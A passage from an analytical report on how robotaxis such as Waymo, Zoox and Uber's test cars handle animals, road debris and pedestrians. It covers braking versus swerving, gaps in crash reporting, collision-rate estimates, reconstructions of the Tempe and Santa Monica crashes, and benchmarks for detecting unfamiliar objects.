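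The values assigned to outcomes in these examples are invented, but needless braking has contributed to real injuries, so developers cannot treat false alarms as a mere annoyance. NHTSA found that hard braking by cars from Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In the subsequent recall, Zoox said its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". None of the debris strikes described above led to a reported injury. This does not show that driving over debris is safer, because the worst objects are rare and hitting a single ladder at freeway speed could do more harm than dozens of damaged tyres.

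Hard braking is riskier when a car is carrying passengers. In June 2025, several tyres fell from a trailer in Phoenix and one went under a Waymo car whose passenger was not wearing a seat belt, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11206* (2025).

Besides damaging the car, striking debris can lead to crashes involving the vehicles behind it. In Mountain View, California, a Waymo car's tyre hit debris, and the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. A car behind then ran into it (NHTSA's *Report 30270-14579* (2026)). In San Francisco in February 2025, a Waymo car hit debris and stopped, and the car directly behind it stopped safely. Two cars further back then collided as one tried to change lanes (NHTSA's *Report 30270-10727* (2025)). C_hit should include such crashes, though a car that stops for debris without touching it can cause similar ones.

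The formula also needs a reliable value for *p*, which is hard to get from networks that are often overconfident about unfamiliar objects. Aurora's avoidance score is an attempt to estimate the danger without identifying the object. Motion can be a clue to weight. A bag that lifts in the wind is probably empty, but a bag that lies still may also be empty if it is sheltered from the wind.

Software can brake moderately while it is still unsure about an object. Suppose a car at 65 mph detects a possible object at 100 metres, takes half a second to react and then slows at 3 metres per second squared. When it is 50 metres away, it will be travelling at about 56 mph and will need to brake at 6.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it had kept its speed, it would need 8.4, more than the hardest braking assumed here. Slowing early keeps a full stop possible while the sensors collect more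 points, and it gives drivers behind more time to respond. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was also meant to deal with false alarms, but the car kept approaching at full speed during that second.

The software must stop the car when slowing down isn't enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's recall over flooded roads, which covered cars that might "slow but not stop" for a lane they had detected as possibly impassable.

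There is little public data on needless braking, because a car that brakes for a shadow produces no crash report unless another vehicle hits it. The Frisc reported that California planned to require robotaxi companies to report "phantom braking", in which a car brakes quickly for a nonexistent object and causes a rear-end collision. These reports would help to estimate C_false, but they would still omit near misses.

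### Steering around it or driving over it

On a fast road, a car needs less distance to move slightly sideways than to stop. It can move 1.5 metres sideways in about 1.7 seconds with a gentle lateral acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, first one way and then the other. At 65 mph, including half a second to react, this takes roughly 65 metres, compared with 75 for stopping. But at 25 mph, moving sideways takes 25 metres and stopping takes only 14.5. A full lane change at 65 mph would take about 91 metres, and the next lane would have to be empty.

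Steering around debris also requires an accurate estimate of the object's edges. In Phoenix in May 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 20 mph began to move left around some debris, hit it with its front right side and was towed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15076* (2026). At that speed the car could have stopped in about 10 metres, so braking would have been safer if it detected the debris from farther away than that.

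Avoiding one hazard can lead a car into another. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The Washington Times (2026) reports that on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. The other hazards may not have been debris, but software that gives too much weight to avoiding debris could make the same mistake.

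Driving over an object works if it is soft, or if it is low enough to pass under the car and narrow enough to fit between the wheels. A car with 15 centimetres of ground clearance can pass over an object 10 centimetres high but would hit one 20 centimetres high. At 75 metres, where the lidar lines in the earlier example are 13 centimetres apart, either object might return just one line of points. The car can wait until it is closer to decide, but at freeway speed it will then be too close to stop.

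In June 2024, a Waymo car travelling at 25 mph in Tempe damaged a tyre on a small rectangular object in the middle of the lane (NHTSA's *Report 30270-7969*). Such an object would normally pass between the wheels of a centred car, so the car may have been off-centre, or the object may have been wider or less stable than it looked. Alternatively, the software may not have detected the object.

Objects can also move when a wheel touches them. In January 2025, a Zoox test car was approaching a dislodged manhole cover in Paradise, Nevada, when its operator took control and drove over the cover with the front right tyre. According to NHTSA's *Report 30610-9722*, the cover tipped up and struck the rear wheel, unseating the tyre and breaking the rim. The car then swung right and hit a concrete planter. The operator could see the cover and presumably knew it was heavy, but misjudged how it would move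 under the wheel.

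## How often it happens, and what the crash counts leave out

Federal crash reports are the main public source on how often driverless cars hit animals and debris. How complete they are depends on what companies have to report, and NHTSA changed those rules in June 2025.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

Under the amended order, companies must report a crash to NHTSA if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, an impact with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, or "certain property damage". They must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. The reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash, so a collision that nobody notices is not reported.

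The order originally covered any physical contact, but it now has a damage threshold. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes the new threshold as similar to those for police reports, typically $1,000.

NHTSA's list of outcomes that make a crash reportable does not mention animals. If a car kills a cat and suffers no damage, the company may not have to report it, unless the cat counts as damaged property. Waymo reported the collisions with both KitKat and the dog at Scott and Eddy streets after the rules changed. Another company might interpret the order differently, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

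Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential, including the narrative. According to NHTSA's guide to the data files, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a redaction for business confidentiality means that the company has claimed it, but the agency may not have agreed. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had withheld the whole text. That leaves coded entries, such as the type of object the car hit, which can be wrong. For example, Waymo did not at first mark the dog in August 2024 as an animal.

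Counting rows in the federal files overstates the number of crashes, because companies file updates and several companies may report the same crash. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents.

### Why KitKat is missing from California's list

California's old rule had a lower threshold for damage but covered fewer cars. Under *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, companies had 10 days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone, but only if the car was operating under a testing permit. The rule therefore didn't cover Waymo's paid rides, which operate under a separate deployment permit.

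California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, listed 915 collision reports as of 9 January 2026. The list has a Waymo entry for 21 May 2023, when a Waymo car with a test driver killed the dog on Toland Street, but none for 27 October 2025, when a Waymo car hit KitKat, or 30 November 2025, when one hit the dog at Scott and Eddy streets. A department spokesperson told The Frisc that Waymo did not have to report those two collisions.

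Whether Waymo reported a crash to the state depended more on the type of permit than on the severity of the crash. The Frisc found no state report from Waymo on a six-car pileup in January 2025 that involved one of its cars and killed a man and his dog in another vehicle. Yet Waymo had reported running over a vacuum cleaner, most likely because that car was operating under a testing permit that night. The department declined to explain when Waymo uses which permit.

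New California rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 require companies to report crashes to the state whatever permit they use, according to the State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Companies must use the federal format and keep reporting even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

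The change may also remove some minor collisions from the state's records. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) aligns the new reports with the June 2025 version of the federal order, which suggests that the federal damage threshold now applies in California too.

California has also begun to collect data on hard braking. The rule covers any event in which a car in automated mode brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. The company must report the type of object that seems to have triggered the braking. The rule is broader than The Frisc expected because it does not require a rear-end collision, so the reports should include cars that braked in time for a dog or braked for a shadow.

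The braking rule applies only to testing, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Waymo told The Frisc that most of its driving in California is commercial service, so most of its near misses with animals there will remain unreported.

### How many animals

The only published total comes from the No Kill Advocacy Center, an animal welfare group. Its *Waymo hits a dog*, published shortly after the collision at Scott and Eddy streets, counts at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo cars since mid-2021, and five deaths. The group cites "publicly available data" but does not list the collisions or explain how it removed duplicates.

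The total is plausible, because the individual federal reports discussed earlier describe 11 animal collisions involving Waymo cars up to the end of November 2025, and two more in 2026. The group's count of five deaths is probably too low. It presumably excludes the dog at Scott and Eddy streets, since the group wrote that the dog's condition was unknown. Waymo later said the dog had died, which would make at least six deaths. Other deaths may have gone unrecorded, because no one stays to check on the animal when a driverless car drives on.

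Collisions with debris are harder to count because people disagree about what qualifies as a crash. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 of their 977 incidents as "not a crash", including running over small debris and being hit by the arm of a parking gate. A rate for debris collisions would therefore depend heavily on which incidents the researcher included.

### A rate per mile

A small count like 14 could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If collisions happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly *k* collisions is

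P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

The 95 per cent interval for λ, which contains the values reasonably compatible with 14 collisions, runs from about 7.7 to 23.5. There would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of 14 or more collisions if λ were 7.7, and the same chance of 14 or fewer if it were 23.5. Waymo uses the same method for its own crash rates.

The count then needs a distance. Companies do not have to give NHTSA their mileage, but Waymo publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. The Frisc reported a total of 127 million miles, apparently from a Waymo report of September 2025. Using that figure, the rate is

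14 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.11 collisions per million miles

or one every 9 million miles. The interval runs from 0.06 to 0.18 per million, or from one every 17 million miles to one every 5 million.

The 127 million miles probably leave out about the last two months of the period. If Waymo drove another 25 million miles in that time, the rate falls to 0.09 per million miles. Using Waymo's latest total of 271.3 million miles would wrongly halve the rate, because that total runs to June 2026 and the count of 14 stops about six months earlier.

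Waymo's mileage excludes cars with test drivers, but the 14 collisions probably include at least two in such cars, with the dog on Toland Street and the raccoon on a San Francisco freeway. Without those two, the rate is 12 collisions in 127 million miles, or 0.09 per million miles, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.17. The federal files record whether anyone was in the driver's seat, so a full recount could correct for this.

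Missing reports could matter more than any of these adjustments. The published rate is best read as a minimum because it leaves out collisions that no one recorded, and the interval allows only for chance. The car at Scott and Eddy streets may not have detected that it hit a dog, and a cat, being lighter, could be even harder to detect. If half of all collisions went unreported, the true rate would be 0.22 per million miles, which is above the top of the interval.

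Waymo's vehicles have driven another 144 million miles since the 127-million-mile figure, more than doubling the total. At 0.11 per million miles, that added distance would produce about 16 more animal collisions. Recounting the newest federal file could show whether the actual number is lower, but the 2025 change in the reporting rules would make any drop hard to interpret.

Teoh and colleagues calculated rates only for Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data, so those companies' rates are unknown. California now requires every company with a permit to report its mileage, including miles driven in passenger service, which should make it possible to calculate rates for other fleets there.

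### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety comparison covers only crashes that injured a person or set off an airbag. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison has no separate category for animals, and it leaves out KitKat's death and a tyre burst by debris because neither injured a person or set off an airbag. It also excludes freeways, where some of the fastest collisions with debris happened.

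Single-vehicle crashes are probably the most relevant category. Waymo's cars had two with injuries, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars rarely injure people in crashes that involve no other vehicle. It is much weaker evidence that they avoid cats, because many human single-vehicle crashes involve drivers who are drunk, speeding or asleep, and software avoids those without being any better at detecting animals.

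Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, although they also rely on Waymo's mileage. They read the federal narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Of 736 incidents on public roads, 159 met or might have met that standard. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles:

64 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.28 per million miles

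Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.06 per million miles. Its rates of single-vehicle crashes and of collisions with fixed objects were both 85 per cent lower, but the fixed-object figure is based on a single crash, and its uncertainty interval includes no difference.

This study also reveals little about animals, because it has no category for them and the police test would exclude most collisions with a cat or small dog. Human drivers rarely report such minor incidents, so excluding them is sensible for a comparison of Waymo with police records, but it leaves out many of the collisions this report covers.

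Missy Cummings of George Mason University is more sceptical of Waymo's record in general. She told The Frisc that driverless cars in California crash about as often as ride-hailing drivers, who crash six times as often as ordinary drivers. Her data, which also include Cruise and Zoox, end in November 2023. Waymo drove about 10 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2023 and 40 million in 2024 alone, so her result covers only a small part of its record. Ride-hailing drivers are still a reasonable comparison, since they do the same work on the same streets, but Waymo says no public data exist to calculate ride-hailing drivers' crash rates across a wide range of outcomes.

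There is no reliable figure for how often human drivers hit small animals to compare with Waymo's 0.11 per million miles. Police records are a poor source because hitting a cat rarely causes $1,000 of damage to a car. Insurance claims are a poor source too, because drivers file them when their car needs repair, which is much more likely after hitting a deer than a small animal.

By a rough calculation, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, and at Waymo's rate about one such driver in 15 would hit an animal. Many people would guess that the real proportion among human drivers is higher, but human drivers also use rural roads, where there are more wild animals, and they remember collisions that a federal report might omit.

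National figures point in the same direction but are no more reliable. No Kill Advocacy Center quotes a claim that cars kill "millions" of small animals such as cats, raccoons and squirrels each year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles annually, so even one million deaths would mean

1 million ÷ 3.2 million ≈ 0.31 deaths per million miles

Waymo's six known animal deaths over 127 million miles come to about 0.05 per million miles. The national figure is vague and includes squirrels, which are unlikely to appear in a crash report whoever is driving, so comparing the two does not show that Waymo is six times safer for animals.

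Time of day also complicates the comparison. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If this is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, they may also meet more cats and raccoons per mile. Waymo says it cannot adjust its human benchmark for time of day because the mileage data it uses are annual averages.

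The best source for a collision rate for human drivers would be cars fitted with cameras that record everything they hit, whether or not anyone reports it. Researchers have already used such recordings to compare crash rates, though the recordings cover limited places and periods. Waymo has probably driven far enough for a useful comparison. If recordings from similar streets showed that human drivers hit 0.22 animals per million miles, twice Waymo's estimated rate, that rate would lie outside the interval around Waymo's estimate. The comparison would be fair only if Waymo's cars recorded collisions just as completely.

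## Replays and simulations of whether the collisions could have been avoided

Companies and investigators usually run a replay to find out whether better software or a more attentive driver would have prevented a particular collision, which a crash rate does not show. They re-create the crash on a computer and change one thing, such as the software, the brakes or the driver. The result depends heavily on what they assume about everything else. The Tempe crash is the most useful example because several organisations tested it in different ways and the NTSB published many of their assumptions.

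### Tests of the Tempe crash

Volvo simulated how City Safety, the emergency braking system that was off during the crash, would have responded to Elaine Herzberg. According to the NTSB, Volvo created 20 variations of her movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the car's video. City Safety avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

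The simulated car warned its driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In the 17 successful runs, it slowed just enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path. At her pace of about 1.75 metres per second, she would have crossed most of the car's width if it had arrived one second later.

Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The assumption about sensors matters more because, in the simulation, City Safety recognised her as soon as she came fully into range, at 50 metres. Uber's system detected her from twice as far away but never identified her correctly.

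The results also seem to slightly overstate what City Safety could do. The system could respond to pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. But the car was travelling at just over 43 mph when the simulated braking began, so an impact at less than 10 mph would require a reduction of more than 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

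Physical tests do not rely on the assumption that sensors are perfect. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the car in the Tempe crash. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European safety programme Euro NCAP found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, travelling at up to 37 mph, could avoid an adult crossing its path. These tests make it likely that City Safety would at least have reduced the force of the impact, but they are weaker evidence that it would have prevented the collision.

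In its own replay, Uber tested its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The company told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It would then have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. From there, the car could have stopped in time by slowing at about 2.6 metres per second squared, only slightly harder than ordinary braking.

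This result is plausible, but the replay is a weak test of the software in general. Uber's engineers already knew what the car had failed to recognise. They had also changed several parts of the system at once, so the replay does not show which change mattered. Nor does it show how often the new version would have braked unnecessarily. Recordings of Uber's many earlier trips along the route would have been a better test, because they presumably included other people crossing there and many harmless objects.

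### What a human driver could have seen

Four nights after the crash, Tempe police tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian at the site. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood at the edge of the left-turn lane with a bicycle. Another officer drove the Uber car towards her and reported seeing her from 637 feet (194 metres). At 45 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

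The driver was moving at 5 mph and knew that someone was there, so 194 metres is the greatest distance at which she was visible, not the distance at which an unprepared driver would have noticed her. The NTSB also noted that the car left a curve only 3.9 seconds before impact, and that drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane. It estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section.

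That estimate seems too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the time the car needs to stop, about 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers much less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that keeps its speed. The car was 74 metres away at the end of the curve, and at 0.92 g, the braking that police measured on that road, it needed about 22 metres to stop. That leaves

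(74 m − 22 m) ÷ 20 m/s = 2.6 seconds

in which to notice Herzberg and brake. In the Cruise case, the consultancy Exponent put the reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds. A driver who took two seconds would have stopped, and one who took three would have reached Herzberg's path at about 27 mph.

### How late Uber's software could have braked

Under Uber's limits of 7 metres per second squared on braking and 5 metres per second cubed on jerk, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its hardest braking. Starting from 20 metres per second, the car would cover

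20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.7 metres

during those 1.4 seconds, and slow to 15.1 metres per second. It would then need

15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres

to stop, which makes 42 metres in total. At a steady speed, the car covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. Because it was already slowing a little for its turn, it was 42 metres away about 2.2 seconds before impact.

The car could have stopped within Uber's limits if its software had made a correct prediction at least 2.2 seconds before impact. Action suppression would not have interfered, because the situation would not yet have counted as an emergency. A straight-line projection of Herzberg's movement could have predicted the conflict 3.9 seconds before impact, 1.7 seconds ahead of that deadline. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, one second too late.

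Even then, the outcome depended on the braking rules. The table shows how fast the car would have been going when it reached Herzberg if it had started braking at that moment, when it was 22 metres away and travelling at 43.2 mph. The calculation leaves out the slight braking already under way.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What the car actually did | 39 mph |
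| Uber's limits at the time, without the one-second delay | About 35 mph |
| Uber's limits after the crash | About 24 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops after about 21 metres |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the braking would still have built up too slowly. The result in the last row is too optimistic, since no car reaches full braking instantly. If full braking began 0.2 seconds later, the car would hit her at about 15 mph, a far less dangerous speed than 39 mph. The software would not have needed to recognise her any earlier to achieve this.

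### An animal coming out from cover

When an animal runs out from behind a parked vehicle, there may be no earlier moment at which to predict its path. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a* needs a distance of

*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

to stop. At 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, and with braking at 7 metres per second squared, this gives the following distances. The reaction times are illustrative.

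| Driver | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibly fast | None | 5.7 m |
| Quick software | 0.5 s | 10.2 m |
| Alert human | 1.0 s | 14.7 m |
| Human taken by surprise | 1.5 s | 19.1 m |

No driver braking at that rate can stop before reaching an animal that appears less than 5.7 metres ahead. Braking at 0.92 g on a dry road reduces that minimum distance to 4.4 metres.

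Whether the car hits the animal also depends on the animal's speed. Suppose a dog appears 2 metres to the side of the car's path and runs straight across at 6 metres per second. It enters the path after a third of a second and leaves it less than half a second later. If the car keeps its speed, its front will hit the dog only if the dog appeared between about 3 and 7 metres ahead. A dog that appears closer runs into the side of the car, and one that appears further away gets across. Software with a half-second reaction time could slow the car by at most about 5 mph before the car hit a dog in that range.

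A cat walking at 1.5 metres per second is in danger if it appears between about 12 and 27 metres ahead. Software that reacts quickly can stop the car within 10.2 metres, so it could always stop in time, but a surprised human driver could not if the cat appeared less than 19 metres away. A collision with a slow animal that was in view is therefore much stronger evidence of a software error than a collision with a sprinting dog.

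According to CarAdvice, Waymo claimed that its car could not have avoided the running dog on Toland Street in 2023, whether or not it braked. At 23 mph, the claim would be true if the dog came out less than 7.5 metres ahead of the car. With the same 2-metre gap, a dog running at 6 metres per second would hit the side of the car, as Waymo described, only if it appeared within about 3.4 metres. Waymo didn't give the distance, so outsiders can confirm only that the claim is physically possible.

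The claim also depends on the speed of 23 mph. At 10 mph, the same software would need less than 4 metres to stop. Driving past every parked vehicle at 10 mph would hold up traffic for little benefit, but slowing down may be reasonable where people or animals are likely to come out, such as beside an encampment or a school.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

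Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not include the calculation, but the reported speeds are enough to estimate the assumptions behind it.

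With constant braking, the distance covered is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed:

Waymo car: 17² − 6² = 253

Model human: 17² − 14² = 93

If both braked equally hard, the model human braked over little more than a third of the distance that the Waymo car did, or 1.3 metres compared with 3.6 metres at 7 metres per second squared. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds, so the Waymo car's whole advantage comes from reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner.

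That is a believable advantage for a computer that watches in every direction. However, the 14 mph figure is sensitive to small changes in the model human's reaction time. If the model human had reacted 0.1 seconds sooner, the impact would have been at about 12 mph, and if it had reacted 0.2 seconds later, it would not have braked before the impact.

### How Waymo defines its model driver

The model in Waymo's comparison was probably NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard when another road user does something surprising. One part of the model uses data from human drivers to estimate when that driver would respond, and another estimates how the driver would brake or swerve. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses NIEON.

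No real driver always performs as well as NIEON, because everyone occasionally looks away from the road. In earlier reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's action. Waymo also simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then uses the best result, an advantage a person would not have. Beating NIEON is therefore a demanding test of how well a car responds to a sudden hazard.

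But some parts of the model, and its application to some situations, rely on expert judgement. If a child comes out between two vehicles, for instance, an analyst might measure the modelled response from when her head first becomes visible or from when it is clear that she will not stop. Those moments could easily be 0.2 or 0.3 seconds apart, which is as large as the advantage Waymo claims. Waymo could settle this by publishing the model's response time and the moment from which it was measured.

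Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as the NIEON model across groups of similar situations, but not to beat it in every variation, because that would be impractical. A good result in one crash is therefore weak evidence about the software as a whole, especially because a company is more likely to publish comparisons that favor it.

### The speed before the emergency

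*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal crashes, separates two ways of preventing a collision. A driver can avoid getting into a dangerous situation or respond well once it has begun. The study uses NIEON to measure only the response.

The Santa Monica comparison also appears to start the model at about the same speed as the car, since the model's impact speed of 14 mph would not make sense otherwise. The comparison cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly, which is the main question in the federal inquiry. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

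The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car covered in 1.6 seconds. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming it was in the same place when she appeared and reacted and braked in the same way. To stop from 15 mph, the square of a car's speed in mph has to fall by 225, and by Waymo's own figures it fell by 253 before the impact.

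She had also nearly crossed the car's path. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so the car might have missed her if it had arrived even slightly later.

A typical human driver would not necessarily have done better. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED, in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. A driver doing 25 mph with the model human's reaction time would probably have reached her path before starting to brake. The car may have driven better than most people would have and still gone too fast for the street. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March 2026.

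A newer model could help answer the question about speed. Schumann, Engström and colleagues argue in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* that earlier models of human drivers cover only particular situations or single aspects of avoidance, such as response times. Their model, which Waymo (2026) calls ReD ("Reference Driver"), continually updates its estimate of what other people might do and chooses its actions accordingly. Waymo says the model can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use.

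Researchers could use ReD to estimate how fast a careful driver would pass a queue of cars outside a school. It would be much harder to apply to KitKat's death, because the best response was to stay parked and researchers would have to model how a driver would work out why a woman was crouching by the car.

### Why simulated tests miss rare events

Replays start from a collision that has already happened, so to prevent a first collision, developers have to test situations that their cars may never have met. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo draws its test scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, its own driving, and expert knowledge of the system and the places where it operates. It then runs each new version of the software through a large library of these scenarios, mostly in simulation.

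An unusual event enters such a library only if someone has recorded it or thought of it. Crash records seldom include cats and small dogs. Kusano and colleagues argue that repeated searching and more than ten years of road testing produce a representative set of scenarios. That may be true for common conflicts, but a year after their paper, two Waymo cars misjudged the same towed pickup in Phoenix.

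Having the right type of event in the library is not enough either, because the details matter. If an analyst varies an animal's speed, direction, size, starting point and lighting, with ten values for each, there are

10⁵ = 100,000

versions of a single encounter. Developers can run only a selection. Cruise's bendy bus crash, for example, depended on an unusual sequence of movements, and a test library could contain hundreds of buses without it.

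Animals add a further difficulty because a simulator needs rules for how they move. Volvo assumed that Herzberg moved in a straight line at constant speed, which is reasonable for someone crossing a road but would be a poor model of a cat. Simulating a cat that walks across the street would not show the risk to one that stays under a parked car, as KitKat did.

A simulator that gives the planning software the true position and class of every object can also hide perception errors, the type that matters most, because it tests only what the car does with perfect information. In a simulation of the Tempe collision, a steady "pedestrian" label would have replaced the changing ones, and Uber's software might well have predicted the crossing and braked.

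According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo tries to avoid this by feeding its software sensor data recorded on a test track, including the noise. It also uses artificial sensor data, generated from a model of how the real sensors perform. By 2022 the share of scenes with artificial data was growing, particularly for events that are hard to stage on a track. Developers can simulate a deer jumping in front of a car or a ladder falling off a van thousands of times without endangering anyone.

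These scenes are stronger evidence the more closely the artificial data match what real sensors would record. Waymo checks its simulations against track tests, which works well for a ladder or a dummy pedestrian. A live dog running in front of a car is much harder to stage safely, though such scenes are often the ones that most need checking. If the software fails in a generated scene, engineers can examine the fault and look for it in recordings from the road. A pass is less informative, because the artificial dog may be easier to recognise than a real one.

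Recorded encounters offer a more realistic starting point. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes both real and simulated collisions. Two of the simulated ones were with crossing vehicles that were out of sight until late. In another, a lorry ran a stop sign and the simulated car braked fully, slowing from 44 to 31 mph before the impact. Developers could do the same with near misses involving animals, for example by altering a recording of a dog that crossed safely so that it runs out half a second later. Most of the sensor data would come from a real dog, but the software would have to generate what the sensors would have recorded after the change.

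## Experiments on detecting objects that have no trained class

Researchers can also test detection without simulating a whole encounter. They train a network on ordinary street scenes, then show it pictures of objects that its training left out. Most train the network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities, using 19 classes such as road, car, person and vegetation.

These networks usually label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They also compute an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be low on the road and high on a dog, because none of the 19 classes is an animal. Researchers outline the odd objects by hand and check whether the high scores fall inside the outlines.

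### Where the odd objects come from

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted mainly to small hazards and lost cargo on the road. The dataset has 112 video sequences with 37 types of object, including a pallet and a football. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists animals and toys among these types, in a group called "emotional hazards". The dataset also counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in Cityscapes. A network that correctly labels a child as a person can therefore get a lower score for not flagging the child as an anomaly.

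In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues relabelled part of Lost and Found and removed the scenes with children and bicycles. They also pasted cut-out objects, including dogs, cats, cows, horses and sofas, into Cityscapes images. In one example, a network labels a tiger as "person" with high confidence.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs, because pasted objects can look unnatural. Its anomaly track has 100 pictures from the web. In 59 of these the only odd objects are animals, and in 23 they are unusual vehicles, such as rickshaws. Its obstacle track has 327 pictures of objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland, including tree stumps, sleighs and stuffed toys. Live animals and debris are therefore in separate tracks. The average odd object fills about 4 per cent of the picture in the anomaly track and 0.1 per cent in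 the obstacle track, so a good score on the animals is weak evidence that a network would detect a distant cat.

For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched existing driving recordings for objects that could block a car and that ordinary datasets rarely label. They collected 1,500 scenes with 34 classes of object, including dogs, pushchairs and debris, though most of the objects are traffic cones and barriers. One source contained a million scenes, of which they kept about one in a thousand.

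Li and colleagues tested detectors that draw boxes on CODA, measuring average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict standards for how well the box must fit. The best detector scored 40.4 per cent on its own dataset and 12.8 per cent on CODA. It found only 23 per cent of the CODA objects even under a looser standard, where the overlap between its box and the true box had to be at least half their combined area. A detector designed to report unfamiliar objects as unknown did no better. These detectors are now four years old, and most recent work reports scores on the pixel-labelling benchmarks instead.

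### What the scores measure

Every method flags a pixel as unknown when its score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the method flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds, and a perfect method scores 100 per cent.

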